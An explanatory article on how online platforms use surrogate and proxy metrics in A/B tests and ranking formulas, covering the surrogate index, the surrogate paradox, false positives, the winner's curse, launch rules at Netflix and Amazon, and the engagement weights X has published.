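Statisticians reserve the word surrogate for an early outcome that meets a stronger condition. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed it in 1989 for clinical trials, where researchers may want to judge a cancer drug by tumour size before they know how long patients live. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, state the criterion as

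treatment ⊥ long-term outcome | surrogates, earlier characteristics

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Suppose first-week listening is the surrogate and 90-day retention is the outcome. Among listeners with the same earlier characteristics and the same first-week listening, those with the new recommendation model must be as likely to stay as those with the old one.

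The criterion fails if the new model affects retention other than through first-week listening, for example by draining the phone's battery. It can also fail when the model's whole effect on retention passes through the surrogate. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* gives an algebraic example, restated here with likes. Suppose a listener's first-week likes equal their enthusiasm for music, plus one if they have the new model. The number of days they later listen equals their likes plus their enthusiasm.

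Now suppose two listeners each liked five songs. One has the old model and an enthusiasm of 5, and later listens on 10 days. The other has the new model and an enthusiasm of 4, because the model accounts for one of the likes, and listens on 9 days. The treatment still predicts the outcome among people with equal likes, so the criterion fails. A team that studied only listeners with the old model would see two extra days of listening for every extra like, and would expect the new model, which adds one like, to add two days. It adds only one, because the second day in the team's estimate reflects enthusiasm, which the new model doesn't change.

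### The surrogate index

A single early metric rarely captures every way in which a change affects retention. Athey and colleagues therefore combine several into a surrogate index, which is the predicted long-term outcome given the surrogates and the user's earlier characteristics:

surrogate index = E[long-term outcome | surrogates, earlier characteristics]

Here E means the average. The method uses two datasets. The first, from the new experiment, contains the treatment and the surrogates but not yet the long-term outcome. The second contains the surrogates and the long-term outcome for other people, and doesn't have to come from an experiment. The team uses the second dataset to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the surrogates, applies the model to everyone in the experiment, and compares the average prediction in the treatment and control groups.

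With a linear prediction, this calculation is multiplication and addition. Suppose that in older data, each extra day of listening in the first week goes with 2 percentage points more retention, and each saved song with 0.5 points. If the new model adds 0.02 days and 0.06 saved songs per listener, the estimated effect on retention is 0.02 × 2 + 0.06 × 0.5, or 0.07 percentage points.

This equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions:

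- Unconfoundedness: nothing that affects the outcomes also determines who gets the treatment, apart from earlier characteristics that the analysis takes into account. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: the surrogates together meet Prentice's criterion.
- Comparability: people with the same surrogates and earlier characteristics have the same long-term outcomes, on average, in both sets of data. This would fail if the older data came from before a price rise that made listeners quicker to cancel.

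Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy cannot be tested when no data contain both the treatment and the long-term outcome. A company that already knows some long-term outcomes from the experiment can check it, but the check may miss violations that matter. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* tried such a check on a public email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The surrogate index had a bias of about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time, yet the check detected a violation in just 11% of repeated splits of the data. In simulations, larger samples let the check detect smaller violations, but they also narrowed the confidence intervals, so smaller violations were enough to make the intervals unreliable.

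A surrogate index can look very precise because it leaves out the variation in retention that the surrogates don't explain. Sigerson and colleagues note that the interval is especially narrow when the surrogates explain little of the variation in the long-term outcome. A narrow interval may therefore be a sign of weak surrogates.

The music example about enthusiasm shows why many experts distrust an index whose weights come from comparing people in ordinary user data. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a range of methods using such data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some estimates had the wrong sign. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe preferred weights learned from experiments. But this requires at least as many long experiments as the index has metrics, and few platforms have enough relevant experiments.

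### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate is good for the outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

Suppose a streaming service rewrites its titles to be more sensational, and clicks rise by 2%. Each 1% rise in clicks is worth 0.05 percentage points of retention because some people discover shows they enjoy. Through clicks, the change therefore adds 0.10 points. But the titles also annoy people who find that a show isn't what they expected, which costs 0.15 points. The net effect is

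+0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 percentage points

A team that looked only at clicks would launch the change and expect a gain. Testing it on more users would make the team more confident, because clicks really did rise. To notice the problem, the team would need another surrogate that captures the annoyance, such as how often people stop watching in the first few minutes.

What the team would learn from past experiments depends on what those experiments tested. If most tested real improvements to recommendations, the true effects on clicks and retention would be positively correlated, and the team would learn to trust clicks just before the new titles made them misleading. If many tested sensational titles, the correlation between true effects could be negative, and the team would rightly learn to distrust clicks. The correlation across users would be positive either way. Bibaut and colleagues show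 that, in a linear model, the relationship between true effects isolates the part of the effect on the goal that passes through the proxy only if effects on the goal by other routes are unrelated to effects on the proxy. Sensational titles break this condition, since the changes that attract the most clicks may also annoy people the most.

The paradox can occur even without a second path. Suppose 80% of subscribers are long-standing and would stay however much they clicked, while for the other 20%, who are new, each extra click raises retention by one percentage point. A change that adds two clicks for every long-standing subscriber and removes one for every new subscriber raises average clicks by 1.4 but lowers overall retention by 0.2 points. A surrogate index could predict this fall if it included how long people had subscribed and let the effect of a click differ between the two groups.

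The best-known case comes from medicine. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. More than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo, probably because the drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythms. The investigators stopped that part of the trial in 1989. Doctors had relied on a correlation across patients, but they could not predict from it what the drugs would do.

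The workshop participants considered complete reversals rare on online platforms. Sigerson and colleagues support this view with a 2012 paper in which Microsoft's researchers could not find any experiment where a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. But like Google's record of no reversals, this finding covers only experiments in which both effects were significant.

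### How well surrogates have predicted long-term effects

A platform can test whether a surrogate works by running long tests, predicting their results from the early data, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* with 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, which contained 1,098 treatment groups. They used the first 14 days of each test to predict the effect on a metric averaged over 63 days. They fitted the prediction on data from either the same users before the test began or users in a similar test.

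This is the study, mentioned earlier, in which early and late decisions agreed about 95% of the time. They agreed when the surrogate index and direct measurement led to the same conclusion about a treatment group (significantly positive, significantly negative or not significant). About 79% of the paper's 63-day results were not significant, so a method that always returned "not significant" would have agreed with them 79% of the time. The 95% also doesn't fit the paper's other figures. About 86.5% of the surrogate index results were not significant, 7.5 points more than for direct measurement, so the two methods could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time.

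The results for launches are more informative. Suppose Netflix had launched every treatment with a significantly positive effect on the surrogate index. Of those treatments, 79% also had a significantly positive measured effect at 63 days, and none had a significantly negative one. They included 65% of all the treatments with a significantly positive 63-day effect. Launching the other 21% would not necessarily have been a mistake, because a 63-day test also misses some real improvements.

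Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing is worth the missed improvements. If a two-week test finds 65% as many improvements as a two-month test, a company needs about 53% more tests to find the same number, and shorter tests could free up enough capacity to run more than that.

But Netflix had an easier task than predicting retention from clicks. Its surrogates were early measurements of the outcome itself, so it did not have to assume that one kind of behaviour leads to another. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average. The 14-day and 63-day results came from the same users, so shared noise made them more likely to agree. The study is good evidence that Netflix can often shorten a test and keep the same metric, but it provides little evidence about whether a different metric could replace it.

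The surrogate index did less well over longer periods. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested it on nine randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy in developing countries. The trials measured outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. The researchers hid these results, built a prediction from earlier surveys of the control group, and used it to estimate the long-term effects.

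On average, the index's estimates were too low by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome, depending on the method. The average true effect was about 0.105 standard deviations, so the estimates were too low by roughly half the effect or more, although the bias was not statistically significant for some methods. But the estimates were more precise, with standard errors about half the size of those from the real long-term results.

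The researchers suggest that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. For example, deworming might raise a child's later income by improving both schooling and social skills, but a survey that records only schooling would capture just part of the benefit. Less convincingly, they also think the bias was partly due to the predictions varying much less between people than the real outcomes did. Even an ideal forecast varies less than the outcome it predicts, and under the surrogacy assumption it would still give the right average effect. Methods that deliberately shrink their predictions can add bias, but ordinary linear regression, which does not shrink them, underestimated the effects by about as much.

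The correlation between predicted and real outcomes ranged from almost 0 to 0.92, but Bernard and colleagues found no relationship between this accuracy and the size of the bias. A model can predict very well which subscribers will stay from how devoted they already are, yet be of no use in predicting what a new feature will do.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimates as a reasonable lower bound on the long-term effect. This might suit development programmes, where the unmeasured effects probably tend to be good if the measured ones are. It would be a mistake for sensational titles, which annoy users. Clicks don't measure that annoyance, so an estimate based on them would be too high.

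### Changes that continue after the test

The surrogate index has another problem because most changes that platforms test are meant to last. It was designed for treatments that end but continue to have effects, such as a job-training course. A new recommendation model, by contrast, keeps choosing songs every day. Its effect on listening in week ten depends partly on what it recommends that week, and measurements from the first two weeks can't capture that part of the effect.

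*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, a study with the Chinese messaging app WeChat, deals with this by predicting one period at a time. The researchers use the test data to learn how each week's behaviour depends on earlier weeks, separately for users with and without the change. They then predict the first week after the test, use that prediction to estimate the next week, and so on. The predictions for users with the change therefore assume that it stays in place. The method requires that earlier exposure affects the future only through the measured behaviour, and that the relationship between one week and the next stays stable.

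One of the two experiments added shortcuts to recently used mini-apps to WeChat's search history. It ran for seven weeks with about 1.3 million users and measured how many days a week they searched. The effect rose sharply during the first two weeks and then levelled off. The method used data from those two weeks to predict an effect of 1.347 in week seven, on the paper's scale, and the measured effect was 1.278.

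Across both experiments, the method had about 60% less bias than two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed that the effect would stay the same as during the test. It was not always more accurate overall, because its estimates could vary more. With the first four weeks of data from the mini-app experiment, the constant-effect forecast had more bias than the method (0.393 against 0.165) but a smaller mean squared error (0.243 against 0.314). Like the Netflix tests, the WeChat study had the advantage that its surrogates included earlier values of the outcome.

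## How a small gain in a proxy becomes a decision to launch

Companies that run thousands of tests a year can't debate each one, so they usually follow a decision rule, a fixed procedure for deciding from test results whether to launch. The simplest rule that Chou and colleagues describe is to launch whichever version has the largest estimated effect on the north star metric. Most companies modify this rule, for example by requiring statistical significance, replacing the north star metric with a proxy metric, or blocking any launch that worsens a guardrail metric. The music streaming service might launch a new recommendation model if likes rise significantly and crashes don't, without considering retention.

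### When the proxy rises and the north star metric is flat

Suppose the service tests the model on 100,000 users in each group. The share of listeners who like a song in their first week rises from 30% to 30.5%, which is statistically significant. Retention rises by 0.01 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Under the rule, this result counts as a win, and the team reports retention as flat.

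"Flat" means that the test could not distinguish the effect from zero. The 95% confidence interval for retention runs from −0.19 to +0.21 percentage points. With 100 million subscribers, that covers anything from 190,000 more cancellations to 210,000 fewer. Nearly all the evidence that the model helps retention therefore comes from earlier tests, in which changes that raised likes also tended to raise retention. That evidence is reasonable if the model resembles those earlier changes, but the company could easily have seen the same results if the model had no effect on retention or slightly reduced it.

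### Few ideas work, so many wins are false

The rise in likes may itself be due to chance. Many people mistake the usual 5% error rate for the probability that a change which passed the test has no effect. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, call that probability the false positive risk. If π is the share of tested changes that have no effect on the metric,

false positive risk = απ / [απ + power × (1 − π)]

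Here α is 2.5%, because half of the errors in a two-sided test look like harm and the company launches only apparent improvements.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. With 80% power, its tests detect 80 of these. Of the 900 ideas that do nothing, 2.5%, or 22 to 23, also pass, so about 22% of the company's wins are false. With only 20% power, the tests detect 20 of the ideas that work, but the same number of useless ideas pass, so more than half of the wins are false.

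Kohavi and colleagues did this calculation with success rates that various companies have published:

| Source of the success rate | Ideas that work | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 50% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% | 31% | 53% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 37% | 59% |

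The results are approximate, since companies count successes differently and nobody knows the true rates. Kohavi and Chen (2024), in *False Positives in A/B Tests*, describe success rates of 10 to 20% as the most common and offer ways to estimate them from a company's win rate, the share of its tests that show a significant improvement. Kohavi gives one such method in a comment on *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. The win rate combines false and true wins:

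win rate = α × π + power × (1 − π)

If 10% of a company's tests are wins and the tests have 80% power, π is about 0.90. So slightly under 10% of the company's ideas work, and about 23% of its wins are false positives.

Very small tests can show large gains that aren't real. In 2021, the website GuessTheTest published a test in which a new landing page raised the conversion rate by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. The old page had converted 3 of 82 visitors and the new one 12 of 75. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a test would need about 41,600 visitors per page to detect a 10% improvement reliably, and that this one had a power of about 3%. Even at Microsoft's success rate, the false positive risk would be 63%.

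Companies can reduce the risk by repeating tests. Kohavi reports that Airbnb's search team lowered its significance threshold to 1% and reruns any test with a p-value between 1% and 10%. Kohavi and Chen propose extending only selected tests, which reduces false positives while adding little to total running time.

These calculations concern the metric the company tests. If that metric is likes, a "true" win is a real rise in likes, whether or not retention improves.

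### Adding up the wins

Most improvements to a key metric are between 0.1% and 2%, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, so teams add up the effects of all the changes they launched to show what they have achieved. Several hundred people on Bing's relevance team measure their progress this way, with a shared goal of raising one metric by 2% a year.

Adding up the estimated effects of winning changes gives too high a total, because changes selected for their good results tend to have smaller true effects than estimated. This is called the winner's curse. Suppose a change truly raises likes by 0.5%, and the standard error is also 0.5%. The estimated gain is significant only if it is at least 0.98%, almost twice the true effect.

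Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, gives a formula for the average exaggeration among changes that pass a launch threshold k. If the true effect is Δ and the standard error is s,

average overestimate = s × φ(c) / [1 − Φ(c)], where c = (k − Δ) / s

Here φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c, and 1 − Φ(c) is the area under the curve above c. In the example, c is 0.96 and the average overestimate is 0.75 percentage points, so the winning estimates average 1.25%, two and a half times the true effect. With 80% power, the winning estimates would average only about an eighth too high.

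When a team adds up ordinary estimates, the errors tend to cancel because some estimates are too high and others too low. Estimates for selected winners are too high on average, so their errors accumulate. Suppose a team tests 1,000 changes a year that have no effect, with a standard error of 0.1% in each test. About 25 pass, with an average estimate of 0.23%, and the team can report a total gain of 5.8%, nearly three times the Bing team's annual goal.

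When an idea succeeds, the Bing team deals with this by running a new test, which it calls a certification experiment. Only the effect in the new test counts towards the 2%. The team chose the change before it had the new data, so luck in the first test doesn't carry over. This works as long as the team also counts disappointing certification results.

Airbnb was an early source of research on the problem. Its data scientist Milan Shen described in a post how the company launched the tests that had significant successful results. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied the total effect of such launches. According to *MUSE* (2025), a later paper on experiment design, they examined how adding up only significant results inflates the total, and proposed estimators that correct for it. The statistician Andrew Gelman, replying to a reader in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the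 “winner’s curse”*, instead recommended a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of many tests together and pulls each estimate towards their average, moving the noisiest ones most.

Kessler applies a simple version of this idea at Amazon:

corrected effect = w × estimated effect + (1 − w) × average true effect

w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Here σ² is the variance of true effects across tests. If σ equals s and the average true effect is zero, w is one half, and an estimated gain of 1.25% shrinks to about 0.62%.

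For Amazon's 2023 tests that met a standard launch threshold on an engagement metric, the correction reduced the total gain by nearly 60%. Two product groups had each contributed 3.6% of the uncorrected total. After the correction, one group's contribution fell to 1.0% of the uncorrected total and the other's to 1.9%. Kessler warns that companies can misallocate resources if they divide them between groups by adding up each group's estimated effects. Here, the uncorrected estimates would have made the two groups look equal when one had probably achieved almost twice as much as the other.

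The size of the correction depends on the distribution the company assumes for true effects. In Kessler's simulations, the corrected total was more accurate than the simple sum unless the company underestimated the variance of true effects by a factor of more than four. However, the corrected total still measures engagement, so it would be just as high if the launches had done nothing for Amazon's long-term goals.

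Researchers define the size of the winner's curse in different ways, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several definitions. Suppose version A truly adds 1.0% and version B 0.8%, but B wins the test with an estimate of 1.5%. The estimate is 0.7 percentage points above B's true effect and 0.5 points above the true effect of A, the better version. A company adding up its gains needs the first figure, because it launched B.

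### Comparing decision rules at Netflix

A company can use its past tests to judge which decision rule would have worked best. Chou and colleagues compare rules by their cumulative returns, the total true effect on the north star metric of all the changes the company would have launched under each rule. This puts rules based on different metrics on the same scale.

Adding up the estimated north star effects of those launches would again give too high a total, because of the winner's curse and the shared noise described earlier. The researchers therefore use cross-validation, which extends sample splitting:

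1. Split the users of each test at random into, say, ten equal parts.
2. Apply the decision rule to nine of the parts to see which version the company would launch.
3. Measure how that version affects the north star metric in the tenth part.
4. Repeat this until each part has served once as the measuring part, then average the results.

The company never measures a version's effect with the same data it used to select that version. But it makes each decision with only 90% of the users, so it misses a few improvements it would have found with all of them, and the estimate comes out slightly too low. Splitting the users into more parts reduces this problem.

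Netflix applied the method to 123 past tests of changes meant to increase engagement, such as improvements to its recommendation algorithms. It had an existing proxy metric and a new one, a weighted sum of other metrics that the researchers had built from past experiments. They compared three rules:

- Launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain in the old proxy, which was the existing rule.
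- Launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain in the new proxy.
- Launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, provided that its effect on either proxy is statistically significant.

The third rule looked far better than the second in the simple sum, but about equal to it under cross-validation. The researchers think the simple sum overstated the third rule's performance partly because the old proxy shares more noise with the north star metric, and partly because a version that can qualify on either proxy has two chances to pass by luck.

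They estimate that the third rule would have increased gains in the north star metric by more than 33% compared with the existing rule. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, depending on the number of parts. If these are two-sided, the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 70%. Netflix adopted the rule because the possible gain was large and switching took little effort. By the time the paper appeared, it had calculated the new proxy for 257 tests.

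That was a sensible bet, although Netflix made it on weaker evidence than companies usually require for a product change. The 33% may be inflated by a winner's curse of its own. The researchers tried several other combinations of the two proxies that they don't report, and the best-looking of several rules probably looks good partly by luck. Cross-validation removes the luck from choosing versions within each test, but not from choosing between rules.

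### Larger tests do not fix a misaligned proxy

Larger tests help prevent false wins caused by noise, but not those where the proxy truly rises without any benefit to the north star metric. Chou shows this in a simulation where the true effects on the two metrics are strongly correlated, at 0.8.

The true effects of the changes follow bell curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the proxy and 0.1 for the north star metric. The proxy has a variance of 25 across users. The team launches a change if its estimated effect on the proxy is significantly above zero in a one-sided test at the 5% level. How often would the team launch a change that has no effect on the north star metric?

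Knowing that the north star effect is zero removes part of the variation in the true proxy effect, but not all of it. The remaining variance is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The average is still zero, so half of these useless changes truly raise the proxy. With n users in each group, the test adds noise with a variance of 2 × 25 / n, or 50/n. The estimated proxy effects of useless changes therefore have a variance of 0.36 + 50/n. The team launches when the estimate exceeds 1.645 standard errors, so

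false launch rate = 1 − Φ( 1.645 × √(50/n) / √(0.36 + 50/n) )

With 1,000 users per group, the threshold is 0.368 and the standard deviation of the estimates is 0.640. The threshold is 0.57 standard deviations above zero, so the team launches about 28% of the useless changes. With 20,000 users per group, the threshold falls to 0.082 but the standard deviation falls only to 0.602, so the team launches about 45% of the useless changes.

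The nominal 5% applies only to changes that have no effect on the proxy. A larger test detects more of the real rises in the proxy, including those that leave the north star metric unchanged, so the false launch rate approaches 50% as the test grows. Even with a better proxy, with a correlation of 0.95, the rate at 20,000 users would be about 40%.

### Blending the proxy with the north star metric

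Chou's solution is to decide on a weighted average of both estimated effects:

blended effect = a × estimated proxy effect + (1 − a) × estimated north star effect

The weight a should depend on the size of the test. For all but very small tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

[Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n]⁻¹ Γ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects, Ω is the covariance matrix of the metrics across users, and z is the significance threshold. Γ contains the covariance of each metric's true effects with those on the north star metric. The term with Ω penalises noise. It shrinks as n grows, and without it all the weight would go to the north star metric. A stricter threshold increases the penalty and shifts weight towards the more precise proxy.

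In the simulation, the proxy gets about 93% of the weight with 1,000 users per group and 11% with 20,000. The table compares the rules using the same values. The middle columns give the probability of launching a change that truly lowers the north star metric by 0.1, leaves it unchanged or raises it by 0.1. The last column compares the average north star gain per test with the gain the company would get if it knew the true effects and launched exactly the changes that help.

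| Rule | Users per group | Harmful change | Useless change | Helpful change | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North star only | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| Proxy only | 1,000 | 3% | 28% | 75% | 73% |
| Blend | 1,000 | 3% | 28% | 75% | 73% |
| North star only | 20,000 | under 0.1% | 5% | 80% | 77% |
| Proxy only | 20,000 | 7% | 45% | 88% | 80% |
| Blend | 20,000 | 0.1% | 21% | 93% | 87% |

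In small tests, the proxy is far better than the north star metric, which misses 86% of the helpful changes. Even with 20,000 users, the proxy is slightly better despite its false launches, because launching a useless change doesn't lower the north star metric. The blend does best in the larger test and almost never leads the team to launch the harmful change.

The table also shows how much weight to give a flat north star result. Suppose the estimated effect is 1 on the proxy and exactly zero on the north star. With 1,000 users per group, the proxy result alone would suggest a true north star gain of 0.076, and the flat result lowers this only to 0.069. With 20,000 users per group, the flat result lowers it from 0.080 to 0.024. A team can reasonably launch on the proxy in the first case, but in the second it should expect less than a third of the gain the proxy alone suggests.

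Chou applied blending to the 15 Netflix tests mentioned earlier, in which clicks are a proxy for plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best rule gives plays no weight. At the typical size of 5 million, clicks get 52% of the weight and plays 48%. At 25 million, the size of the largest tests, plays get about 90%. These percentages depend on the units of the two effects, so a weight of 52% doesn't mean that clicks determine half of the decision. In the simulation, for example, effects on the proxy are ten times as large as effects on the north star metric, so even with 11% of the weight, the proxy contributes slightly more than the north star metric to the variation in true blended effects.

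The blend had the highest expected return at every test size. More surprisingly, deciding on clicks alone produced more plays than deciding on plays alone, even with 25 million users per group. This strongly supports using proxies. Shared noise doesn't seem to explain the result, because the relationship between the two metrics was almost the same after Chou split the users of each test. But the returns come from a model fitted to only 15 tests, not from actual launches. Plays are also a form of engagement, so the comparison doesn't show whether either rule keeps more subscribers.

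A good proxy also makes smaller tests worthwhile. Chou shows that, at ordinary significance thresholds, the average return per user falls as tests grow, so a company should use spare users for a new test instead of enlarging existing ones. In the simulation, a company would gain about 17 times as much from twenty tests with 1,000 users per group as from one with 20,000, provided it has twenty equally promising ideas.

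This seems to conflict with the advice of Kohavi and colleagues, who want companies to discourage tests with low power. The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm a false launch does. Chou measures returns only by the effect on the north star metric, so launching a useless change counts as no loss. Kohavi and Chen argue that false positives are expensive in many kinds of software. Spotify's *What is a False Positive Rate (Type I Error)?* describes how a team may assign engineers to extend a feature and plan further work around an effect that doesn't exist.

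This drawback matters more because most ideas fail. Suppose nine out of ten ideas leave the north star metric unchanged and the tenth raises it by 0.1, with the launch probabilities in the table. In the small test, about three quarters of launches would be useless whether the team used the proxy or the north star metric, but the proxy would find five times as many good ideas. In the large test, 82% of launches based on the proxy would be useless, compared with 36% of those based on the north star metric. The proxy is still the better choice if a useless launch does little harm, but it may not be if each one takes up months of engineers' time.

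### How goals and rewards favour the proxy

The people who choose what to build often have their own reasons to prefer a gain in the proxy. Schultzberg writes that companies often evaluate teams on quarterly metrics and celebrate a team if the proxy looks good that quarter. By the time the long-term data arrive, the team may be working on something else. The team whose 20% gain in a proxy hardly moved the north star metric had also learned to think about getting more likes instead of helping people find music they would love.

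This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a team at the music service can either make the like button more prominent or improve the recommendations in a way that raises retention by 0.05 percentage points. As calculated earlier, a test with 100,000 users per group has only a 13% chance of showing a significant gain in retention from the better recommendations. A test of the button will almost certainly show a gain in likes. If the company rewards teams for significant results, improving the recommendations is riskier for the team's next review, even though it would retain 50,000 more subscribers.

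Many companies predict a user's lifetime value from early behaviour and present the result as a long-term metric. Schultzberg warns that if such a model gives likes a large weight, a team can raise likes by 15%, see the predicted value climb, and report a long-term gain that it has never observed. The team may keep doing this for months if it doesn't know what the model contains.

Some companies give credit more carefully. Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* reports that most product teams on Facebook's main app measured the combined effect of everything they had launched over six months by comparing other users with a small group that had received none of the changes. This estimated the total directly, without adding up the results of winning tests. But the six months matched the company's cycle of goals and performance reviews, so a change launched in the last week of the cycle had only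 a week to affect retention before the measurement.

The Bing team's certification experiments correct for luck, but they measure the same metric as the original tests. If a change raises that metric without helping anyone search, it will usually do so again in the second test, and the team will get full credit for it.

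## How engagement proxies enter the ranking formula

A launch review uses a proxy metric to choose between two versions of a product. Inside the product, engagement proxies act far more often, because the recommender system has to put thousands of candidates in order almost every time someone opens the app. On many platforms, a model predicts how likely this person is to take each of several actions on each item, such as liking it or commenting on it. A formula then adds up the predictions:

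score = Σ weight × predicted probability

The sum covers all the actions, and the app generally shows the items with the highest scores first.

Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a comment. For post B, the chances are 4% and 2%. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of w,

score of A = 0.10 + 0.005w

score of B = 0.04 + 0.02w

B scores higher than A when 0.015w is more than 0.06, which means the comment weight w is above 4. In 2018, Facebook gave more weight to comments and other interactions between people. Only the ratios between weights matter here, since doubling all of them leaves the order unchanged.

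### Where the predictions come from

The model learns from logs of what people did each time the app showed them a post. Each possible action is labelled 1 if the person took it and 0 if not, and training adjusts the model until its predictions match these labels as closely as possible. If 40 out of 1,000 similar showings led to a like, the model should predict about 4%. At X, formerly Twitter, the model is called Phoenix and builds on Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, Phoenix uses each person's past likes, replies, viewing time, profile visits, and blocked or muted accounts.

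Engineers train ranking models on likes and comments because these belong to a particular item and usually arrive within minutes. Retention is harder to use as a label. A listener may hear 300 recommended songs in a month and then stay or cancel, and nobody can tell from that one outcome which songs mattered. The outcome also arrives too late for a model that has to learn from yesterday's posts.

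These labels reflect how much exposure a post got as well as how good it is. *Producer Engagement* describes a Twitter experiment in which researchers raised the relevance scores of randomly chosen users' tweets for two weeks. Twitter showed those tweets more often and more prominently, and they received more engagement. Because the researchers chose the users at random, the extra engagement came from the exposure rather than from better writing.

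Raw counts depend heavily on reach. A post that 1% of viewers like gets 10,000 likes from a million views, while one that 5% like gets only 500 from 10,000 views. Dividing by views corrects for this but not for placement. If the same post would get likes from 6% of viewers in the first slot and 3% in the tenth, a model that ignores the slot will overestimate the appeal of the kinds of posts that earlier rankings put at the top. Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the model the slot as an input during training, then scoring all candidates as if they were in the same slot. They can also show a small share of posts in random order.

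Training labels also reflect who is most active. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, an expert comment from a German media research institute, argues that populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of likes, replies and reposts, so a model trained on these interactions can favour those accounts even if no line of code mentions politics. The published code is not enough to determine whether this happens at X, because the effect would come from the training data.

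### The weights X has published

X is the only major social network to have open-sourced parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The algorithm's weights are therefore the best public example of how a platform values different kinds of engagement.

Twitter first released code in March 2023. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, reported that a predicted reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and one that the tweet's author then answered counted as much as 75. Twitter soon changed the weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a reply at 13.5, half the earlier value, and a retweet at 1. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted at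 the time that platforms often change such weights.

X published a new system in January 2026 and updated the code in May. Both releases explained how the system worked but left out the weights, which X added on 13 August (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). The August column below follows a table that the agency Foreground Digital copied from X's code for *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). Its weights match those in Hutchinson (2026), *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, and JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* wherever they overlap. The December column comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of Claude. For 2023, the weights for reports and answered replies come from Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, and the rest come from Landian News. A dash means that these accounts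 give no figure.

| Predicted action | 2023, revised | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | – | 20 | 20 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | – | – |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Sharing by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 | 4 |
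| Click | – | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Profile click | 12 | 0 | – |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 | −234 |

The rows don't always match exactly across years. In 2023, for example, the parameter for profile clicks had "good_profile_click" in its name, so it probably counted only some profile visits.

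With the August weights, post A from the earlier example scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 5, or 0.075. Post B scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5, or 0.12, so B comes first.

### What a weight does and doesn't mean

These weights alone can't support the conclusion in Hutchinson's article that X's algorithm focuses mainly on shares. X's engineers explain in a code comment, which JOPR and Foreground Digital both describe, that a weight reflects how often people take an action as well as how much X values it. Suppose a typical post has a 2% chance of a like and a 0.05% chance that the viewer copies the link. Each then adds 0.01 to the score, although the weight on copying is 40 times the weight on likes. An action affects the ranking only to the extent that its weighted probability differs between posts.

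JOPR points out that the weights multiply predictions for one particular viewer. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, although these may influence later predictions through training. Dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes was therefore another common mistake. Small predicted chances of a bad reaction can change the order. B leads A by 0.045, and 0.045 / 234 is about 0.0002. If this viewer's predicted chance of reporting B exceeds their predicted chance of reporting A by one in 5,000, A moves narrowly ahead.

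The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in 2023 because it lets people improve their own feeds by marking what they don't want. The weight makes the formula slightly less dependent on engagement as a sign of approval, but it helps only with posts that people dislike enough to mark. Someone who reads an irritating thread to the end and replies angrily still produces mostly positive labels.

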